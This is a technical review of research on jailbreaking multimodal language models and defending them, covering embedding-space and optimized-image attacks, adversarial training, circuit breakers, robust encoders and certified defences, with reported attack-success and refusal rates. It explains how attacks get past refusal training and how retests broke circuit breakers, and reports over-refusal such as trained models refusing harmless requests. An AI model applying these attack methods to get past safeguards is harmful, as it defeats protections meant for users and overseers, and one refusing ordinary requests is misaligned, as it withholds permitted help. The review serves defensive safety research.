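*Bridging the Modality Gap* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter rule to speech in the first stage of training. The system replaces each speech vector with the token embedding that has the highest cosine similarity to it, while the projector and some added weights in a small Qwen model learn to work with the result. It got 7.88% of words wrong on clean read speech, compared with 3.78% for a similar system without the restriction, but did slightly better on a more varied set of recordings, at 43.4% compared with 46.1%. A model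 can evidently learn to transcribe speech through vectors that are all exact token embeddings, although the same replacement would ruin the speech vectors of a finished model.

The second stage relaxes the rule to a weighted sum, with weights that depend on cosine similarity:

*A*ⱼ = exp(cos(*z*, *e*ⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(cos(*z*, *e*ₖ))

With the 100 highest-weighted tokens, errors fell to 3.74% on clean speech and 29.0% on the varied recordings. With all 151,936 tokens, the error rate exceeded 100%. The researchers attribute this to noise from so many tokens. The formula made it likely, because a cosine is between −1 and 1, so no token's weight can be more than e², or about 7.4, times another's. An average over the whole vocabulary is therefore nearly the same vector for every sound. This stage also trains the embeddings in the connector's own table, so the connector's output can leave the hull of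 the language model's original token embeddings.

Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Text All You Need?*, keep the embedding table fixed. Their connector, C-Gate, scores the whole vocabulary for each short segment of audio, then averages the embeddings of the 16 highest-scoring tokens, using weights that sum to one. When connected to Qwen2.5-7B, it got 3.98% of words wrong on clean speech and identified the speaker's emotion correctly in 84.3% of recordings.

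None of these four papers reports results on refusal or on optimized attacks. They test transcription, emotion, documents and ordinary questions. For C-Gate, Hsu and colleagues also trained attention weights in the language model, and its score for following precise written instructions fell from 71.4% to 59.3%. Training that disturbs instruction-following on plain text could also disturb refusal, even if every speech vector is inside the hull.

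### Inside the hull but far from every token

Being in the convex hull is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because an average of many tokens can be unlike all of them. For *k* equally long, orthogonal embeddings, its cosine with each is only 1/√*k*. If any two of them have a cosine of *c* instead, this becomes

√((1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) / *k*)

The average cosine between two tokens in Gemma-2-2B is 0.13, so an average of 16 typical tokens would have a cosine of about 0.43 with each of them and be about 0.9 token lengths away. It would be less similar to each of them than a token usually is to its closest neighbor (0.63), but still much closer to tokens than the speech vectors from an ordinary adapter are.

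C-Gate's soft tokens are close to plain averages of token embeddings. Their cosine similarity with the unweighted mean of the 16 selected embeddings was 0.94 to 0.95, and setting all 16 weights equal raised the word error rate only from 4.0% to 5.9%. Keeping only the top token raised it to 337%, so the model relies on the blend. The selected tokens don't spell out the speech. The most frequent ones were unrelated word pieces that appeared in nearly every recording, so a text filter applied to them would detect little of what the speaker had asked for.

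AlignVLM seems to blend even more tokens. When Masry and colleagues averaged the weights over all patches of 100 document images, no token had more than 1.2% of the total. An average can be spread out even if each patch uses only a few tokens, but the researchers argue that a patch contains too much information for a few tokens to express. Punctuation received the most weight, mainly from white areas of the page.

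A vector's position in the hull also doesn't determine what it means to the model. Hsu and colleagues shuffled the embeddings in C-Gate's table, which leaves the hull unchanged, and the system got more than 97% of words wrong. The speech bridges whose outputs landed near tokens but were still unreadable are further evidence of this. Masry and colleagues describe the hull as the region that the language model can interpret, but text inputs never reach the hull's interior. Refusal training on text covers the corners and has to generalize to everything between them.

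### What an optimized picture could still do

Restricting soft tokens to weighted averages of token embeddings, as AlignVLM does, still leaves an attacker who optimizes the image plenty of room to move them. Because there are more tokens than embedding dimensions, the convex hull of the token embeddings has an interior, and a small enough step in any direction from an interior point stays inside the hull. Embedding-space attacks have succeeded with very small steps. The attacker still has to produce the step by changing pixels, but the output of AlignVLM's softmax varies smoothly with the pixels, so the gradient remains useful.

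Masry and colleagues added random noise to the image encoder's output, and the average score on document tasks fell by 1.7 points with their connector, compared with 25.5 with an ordinary projector. They attribute this to the convex hull constraint, but their connector also rescales its values twice before the softmax, which could account for some of the stability. Random changes also tend to cancel out in an average over thousands of tokens, but an attacker would choose changes that add up.

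The closest thing to a direct test is the attack on Chameleon that used the probability shortcut, which in effect gave the model a weighted-average connector. The optimized pictures succeeded on most harmful requests even though their embeddings stayed inside the hull. A model built around such a connector might resist better, because Chameleon had not been trained on blended tokens and its vocabulary includes special tokens for pictures.

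C-Gate would be harder to attack with gradients, because most of the information is in which 16 tokens it selects, and that selection changes in jumps. A smooth substitute for the selection might get around this, as one did for Chameleon's tokenizer.

Sharing a connector between models, as Liao and colleagues propose, could help attackers. If optimized pictures usually fail to transfer because models have different projectors, a shared connector would remove much of that obstacle. The models would receive similar blends of the same words, so a picture optimized on a small open model might work more often on a larger one, though further training of the connector could reduce the similarity.

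These designs probably won't do much to stop a harmful request written in the image, because a useful connector has to preserve the meaning of any text in the image. AlignVLM, for example, is meant mainly for reading documents.

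## Training refusal on continuous inputs

The opposite strategy leaves the input space unrestricted and trains the language model to refuse harmful inputs across more of it. Nobody can collect examples of every harmful sequence of vectors, so developers have to generate examples by attacking the model during training.

### Attacking the model during training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced the standard method, continuous adversarial training (CAT). Each example consists of a harmful request with embeddings *e*, a harmful answer *y*₋ and a refusal *y*₊. An inner step keeps the model's weights *θ* fixed and searches for a small change to every embedding that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

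*δ*\* = argmax log *p*_θ(*y*₋ | *e* + *δ*), with ‖*δ*ᵢ‖ ≤ ε at every position *i*

This is an embedding-space attack with a limit on how far each vector may move. The outer step then keeps *δ*\* fixed and adjusts the weights to minimize

log *p*_θ(*y*₋ | *e* + *δ*\*) − log *p*_θ(*y*₊ | *e* + *δ*\*) − log *p*_θ(*y*ᵤ | *e*ᵤ)

The last term rewards good answers *y*ᵤ to ordinary requests *e*ᵤ, because without it a model can learn to refuse everything. Suppose the attacked request gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.6 and the refusal 0.1. The first two terms then add up to 1.8. If an update swaps the two probabilities, the sum falls to −1.8. The inner step then searches for a new weakness in the updated model. Researchers call this a min-max problem because one step maximizes what the other minimizes.

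The logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, so training could keep lowering the total loss by making harmful answers less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models trained this way often stopped answering harmless requests, so they gave each of the first two terms almost no weight once it passed a cutoff. They also proposed a variant, CAPO, which compares the model with its original version and doesn't require training on ordinary requests.

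The inner step takes little compute because it works with vectors. An earlier method, R2D2, trained against optimized strings of tokens and needed 1,568 seconds per batch on one processor, compared with 3.2 seconds for CAT.

### A radius smaller than the gap between tokens

The radius ε determines which inputs the model is trained on. The main text of Xhonneux and colleagues' paper sets it at 5–10% of the average token length, but an appendix lists 30% for two models. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of *c* are √(2 − 2*c*) lengths apart. A typical token has a cosine of about 0.6 to its nearest neighbor, so it is about 0.9 token lengths away. A typical speech vector in Gemma is about 1.3 token lengths from its nearest token, and LLaVA's image vectors are much further away. Even the noise that got past Phi-4-mini's refusals moved each vector by 0.39 token lengths.

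With a radius of 0.05, the inner step hardly ever reaches another token, let alone an ordinary image or speech vector. Training with this small radius still helps a lot against text attacks, which replace or add whole tokens. That would be surprising if refusal training worked only by covering regions of the input space. The table shows results on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, before and after training. AutoDAN searches for persuasive wordings with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model reword the request. The last column is the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered.

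| Model and training | Optimized string | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

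Much of this effect comes from the embedding changes themselves. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma on the same data with CAPO's loss but no attack, the success rate of optimized strings fell by only 2.5 percentage points. With a single-step attack, it fell by 62.5 points. This is likely because small steps reveal the directions along which refusal weakens fastest, and some text attacks exploit the same directions. CAT was less effective against PAIR in two models, perhaps because a reworded request differs from the original in more than a few sensitive directions.

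The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to optimized strings. Their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, so the true correlation could be much weaker.

### Why a larger radius might help

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation of why training on altered embeddings helps against altered text. They study a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from *N* examples in its input, and an attacker who changes the last *M* of them by up to ρ each. After adversarial training with radius ε, the expected error under attack is at most of the order of

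(1 + *M*ρ²/*N*²) · Σ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε increases the denominator and lowers the bound.

The bound gives the direction of the effect but probably not its size. If σ_min is 1 and the embedding matrix stays the same, a radius of 0.05 lowers the fraction by less than 0.001%, while a radius of 1 halves it. Lowering the upper bound also doesn't prove that the error is lower.

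With a larger radius, a change can be big enough to turn a harmful request into something else, and the model would still be trained to refuse it. Xhonneux and colleagues describe larger radii as making models more robust and less useful. However, in their appendix, optimized strings work better and test scores rise as ε grows, so the paper doesn't establish how the radius affects robustness or usefulness.

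*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) sets the radius to infinity and limits only the number of attack steps. This still limits the distance in practice, because if each step changes every coordinate by at most α, then *K* steps can move a vector of *d* coordinates by at most α*K*√*d*. The model therefore trains only on inputs that a short search can reach from each request.

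### Starting from better requests

Another way to cover more inputs is to start the search from different points. For half of the training batches, *MixAT* (2025) has a language model paraphrase the harmful request persuasively, then searches for a small change to the paraphrase's embeddings. It uses the plain request for the other half.

The evaluation is stricter than most because a request counts as broken if any of seven methods works, including simply asking. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests that sound risky.

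| Model | Training | Broken by any method | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | none | 100% | 98.8% |
| | CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| | MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| | CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| | MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 100% | 99.2% |
| | CAT | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| | MixAT | 15.0% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 100% | 98.8% |
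| | CAT | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| | MixAT | 7.5% | 47.2% |

(The paper's text gives 12.5% for MixAT on Zephyr, but its main table has 15.0%.)

MixAT is much harder to break than CAT, but three of the four models it produced refuse more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. For Llama-3-8B, the share of harmful requests for which every attack failed rose from 10% with CAT to 75% with MixAT, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 60%. On the *z* scale from the blank-picture tests, these are increases of about 1.9 and 2.3, so a greater readiness to refuse anything that sounds risky could explain the whole gain. For Zephyr, the increases are about 3.3 and 1.6, so that model seems to have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. These estimates are rough because they rely on only 40 harmful requests.

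The inner step also has to generate attacks against the current model as training changes it. Generating all the training attacks in advance on the original Llama-3-8B raised the share of requests that got past the trained model's refusal from 25% to 52.5%.

Hu and colleagues argue that the bigger gap is in ordinary language. They use a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, to work backwards from a harmful answer to requests that might plausibly have led to it. Their method, DAT, keeps the 16 most effective of 1,000 such requests for each harmful behavior and applies CAT to them. The results for Llama-3-8B come from 100 harmful requests:

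| Training | Optimized string | Many random alterations | Plausible requests from the diffusion model | Any attack | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT with optimized strings | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Plausible requests, no embedding attack | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

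A model needs training on both embedding changes and more varied text, because they fix different weaknesses. CAT nearly eliminates attacks that rely on odd strings but still fails on fluent requests. Those requests are made entirely of familiar tokens, so distance from the token manifold can't explain the failures. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rate at which at least one attack succeeded was 93% with CAT and 18% with DAT.

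DAT has an advantage in this comparison because the strongest attack uses the same diffusion method that supplied its training data. DAT also scores well below the untrained model on XSTest. The untrained Llama-3-8B scores 66.0% here and 98.0% in *MixAT*, so the two papers must score XSTest differently, and only comparisons within each paper are meaningful.

### Newer versions, and what they cost

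Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, change how training combines the losses from different examples. CAT averages them, so a rare request that is still easy to break has little influence. Their method, WARDEN, in essence replaces the average with

*T* log(mean of exp(*L*ᵢ/*T*))

where *L*ᵢ is the loss on example *i*. Suppose four requests have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The average is 2, and each request has a quarter of the influence. With *T* = 1, the formula gives 3.7 and the hardest request has 95% of the influence. With *T* = 10 it gives 2.2, and the hardest request has 33%.

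On Mistral-7B, this lowered CAPO's average attack success from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version combined with CAT lowered attack success to 0%, but the model then answered only 65% of 40 simple harmless requests. Another version lowered attack success from 6.25% to 4.5%, and the model still answered nearly as many of the harmless requests as it does with ordinary CAT.

Fu and Wang's theory favors embedding matrices whose singular values are neither very large nor very small, so their method adds a penalty on the variance of those values. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older reference model:

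| Model | Optimized strings: before, CAT, with penalty | Win rate: before, CAT, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6%, 12.6%, 16.4% | 76.9%, 36.7%, 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6%, 7.4%, 7.6% | 91.0%, 15.8%, 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2%, 3.4%, 2.4% | 86.0%, 45.7%, 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2%, 20.6%, 16.8% | 91.1%, 77.1%, 74.1% |

The penalty made Vicuna much more useful but made Llama-3.1 worse. Standard tests can miss much of the damage visible in the low win rates. Xhonneux and colleagues note that multiple-choice tests usually leave out the markers of a chat, so a model that refuses too much in conversation can still get a normal score. When they put 5,700 ordinary exam questions to Zephyr in chat form, the original model refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308. The R2D2 version had apparently learned to react to the grammar of a request. It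 refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please".

### Changing the hidden states

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea further inside the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the network into a lower part *f*, which turns text into hidden states, and an upper part *g*, which turns those into an answer. The attack adds a change *δ* to the hidden states, again within a fixed radius, and training minimizes the loss of *g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*). Images and audio pass through the same layers as text, so this might protect against attacks that use them, even without image or audio examples in training. However, the changes start from hidden states that text produces, and the hidden states of images can stay separate from those even in the last layer.

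The method is hard to tune. In the *MixAT* tests on Zephyr, one version answered 93.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, but attacks succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests. Another version lowered the attack success rate to 52.5% but answered only 38.4% of the XSTest requests. Much of the recent work aims to reduce the compute required. For example, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a lighter version with attacks that take less compute.

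Circuit breakers also act on hidden states but need no attack during training. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, aim to disrupt the states that produce harmful text, whatever input led to them. They run harmful text through a frozen copy of the model and through the copy in training, and compare the states *h*:

reroute loss = max(0, cos(*h*_old, *h*_new))

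If the old state is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8), the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero once the two states are at a right angle, so the model can no longer continue the harmful text as before and often produces nonsense. A second loss, ‖*h*_old − *h*_new‖, keeps the states for ordinary conversations unchanged. For models that already refuse, training leaves out the harmful requests and uses only the answers, so the method depends much less on what requests look like.

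In the first results, the average success rate across plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. Scores on a conversation test barely changed. Even embedding-space attacks with no limit on distance succeeded only 15.7% and 9.6% of the time on the two models, respectively.

### Retesting circuit breakers

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) doubted those last two figures in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, because attacks with no limit on distance normally defeat any network. They reran the embedding attack with a different optimizer and a more meaningful starting text, and the success rate rose to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3. When they collected 20 answers per request during the search and counted a success if any of them was harmful, the attack succeeded on every request for both models.

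Part of the jump to 100% comes from having more tries, and the study has no baseline with 20 tries and no attack. But the rise to over 50% came without extra tries, so the original test underestimated the attack. The attack also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral model, so circuit breakers gave no protection that this test could detect. Schwinn and Geisler recommend treating high robustness against unlimited embedding attacks as a sign that the attack may have been weak.

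Adversarial training doesn't stop changes of unlimited size either. When Xhonneux and colleagues attacked all their trained models with no limit on the size of the change, the loss fell to zero for every model, well past the point where the models began complying with every harmful request. The trained models were more robust to changes within the radius used in training.

Attacks limited to text also get past circuit breakers. In tests by Hu and colleagues on a Llama-3 model with circuit breakers, trying many random alterations of each request succeeded on 56% of requests, and using plausible requests generated by the diffusion model succeeded on 92%.

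### Text-trained circuit breakers and optimized pictures

Circuit breakers worked much better against adversarial images on Chameleon. Rando and colleagues trained them on text alone, then optimized new images against the protected model. The results include attacks that used the shortcut in place of Chameleon's tokenizer, so the input vectors could lie away from every token embedding.

| Attack on Chameleon-7B | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers |
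|---|---|---|
| Picture for each request, probability shortcut | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Picture for each request, direct shortcut | 70.0% | 3.8% |
| One picture for all requests, direct shortcut | 72.5% | 6.3–10.0% |
| Optimized string for each request | 63.8% | 10.0% |

Training on text protected the model from vectors that text can't produce, which is good evidence against the strict version of the coverage explanation. The protection probably carried over because pictures and text lead to similar hidden states once the model starts writing a harmful answer. The direct shortcut, which gives an attacker the most freedom over the vectors, did slightly better than the probability shortcut.

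The result is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, Rando and colleagues report that circuit breakers often made the model produce gibberish, and they didn't count answers with more than 15 unusual characters as successful attacks. With the probability shortcut, the protected model refused only 66.2% of the requests, so about a third of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Second, they don't describe checking many answers per request, which is how Schwinn and Geisler raised their success rate from about half to 100%. A stronger search might find pictures that get harmful answers.

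### Robust image encoders

Training a robust image encoder applies the min-max problem to pixels. The inner step looks for the small change to a picture that most alters the encoder's output, and the outer step trains the encoder to keep its output stable. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. The first, used by FARE and Sim-CLIP, fine-tunes an existing CLIP encoder while keeping its output close to the original, so a developer can swap the new encoder into a finished model. The second trains a large robust encoder without that constraint and then trains the multimodal model around it. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) takes the second approach and reports that the resulting model withstood both types of jailbreak picture in its tests.

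Such an encoder limits how far a small change to the pixels can move the soft tokens. It doesn't bring the soft tokens closer to the vocabulary or teach the model to refuse, so it should do little against a blank picture or a harmful request written in an image. In the REGAP tests, which mostly used unoptimized pictures, a robust encoder alone lowered LLaVA's average unsafe rate by only about six points. An attacker who doesn't care what the picture looks like can also make changes far larger than those the encoder was trained on.

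Other methods train the parts after the encoder. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) optimizes free vectors in the inner step, then trains the model to refuse despite them while still answering ordinary questions about pictures. *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) concentrates on the projector because it is much smaller than the language model, and trains against attacks that combine pictures and text.

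### Refusal examples with pictures

The most direct way to fix text-only refusal training is to add examples with pictures. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* does this with the encoder and projector frozen, so each picture produces the same soft tokens before and after training. Any change in refusal must come from how the language model responds to those vectors. The training data also includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because training only on refusals would reward the model for refusing too much.

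The two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B from the blank-picture tests show how large that problem can be. With a blank picture attached, the version trained with VLGuard's safety examples refused 71.9% of the harmless requests, while the version trained without them refused 4.8%. Both had a sensitivity of about 1.1, so in these tests the safety examples made the model much stricter but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The harm was always in the text, so the model may still have learned to recognize harmful pictures.

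*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) trains the language model to answer questions about threat-related pictures. This aims to make the model more cautious in general without explicitly teaching it to refuse. The paper checks for excessive refusal by counting refusals on MM-Vet, a test of general picture understanding. Like the everyday instructions in the study of safety neurons, these questions might not reveal a shift in the refusal threshold.

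### What anyone can prove

The inner step of adversarial training runs a short search for the worst change to an input, and the search may miss it. A certificate would instead prove that no change up to a given size can alter the outcome.

The published certificates cover text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o to detect harmful requests and has it judge many randomly altered copies of each one. On AdvBench, the certified radius averages 2.02 token changes, so an attacker who replaces any two tokens in a typical request provably can't get it past the detector. An optimized attack string often has 20 tokens. The radius can't grow much, because replacing a few words can make a harmful request harmless.

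*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also measures its certificate in token edits. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, counts changed characters and assumes that an attack always fails once enough of them change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attack success declines gradually as more characters change, and replaces this assumption with a limit on how often attacks still succeed after the changes, so its guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of that limit.

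The same kind of proof could work for embeddings, but it would cover only tiny changes. Suppose a detector were right on 99.9% of noisy copies of a request, where the noise added to each GPT-J token embedding was as long as the embedding itself (0.031 per coordinate). Under the formula used for denoising images, the certificate would cover a total change of only 0.096 across the whole request, or about 5% of the length of one token embedding.

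A guarantee over all embeddings would have to cover every possible text as well as every vector between and beyond the tokens. It also conflicts with what language models are for, since a useful model can repeat, translate or continue whatever it receives. If a model can write a harmful answer, someone who can choose every input vector can probably find inputs that produce it.
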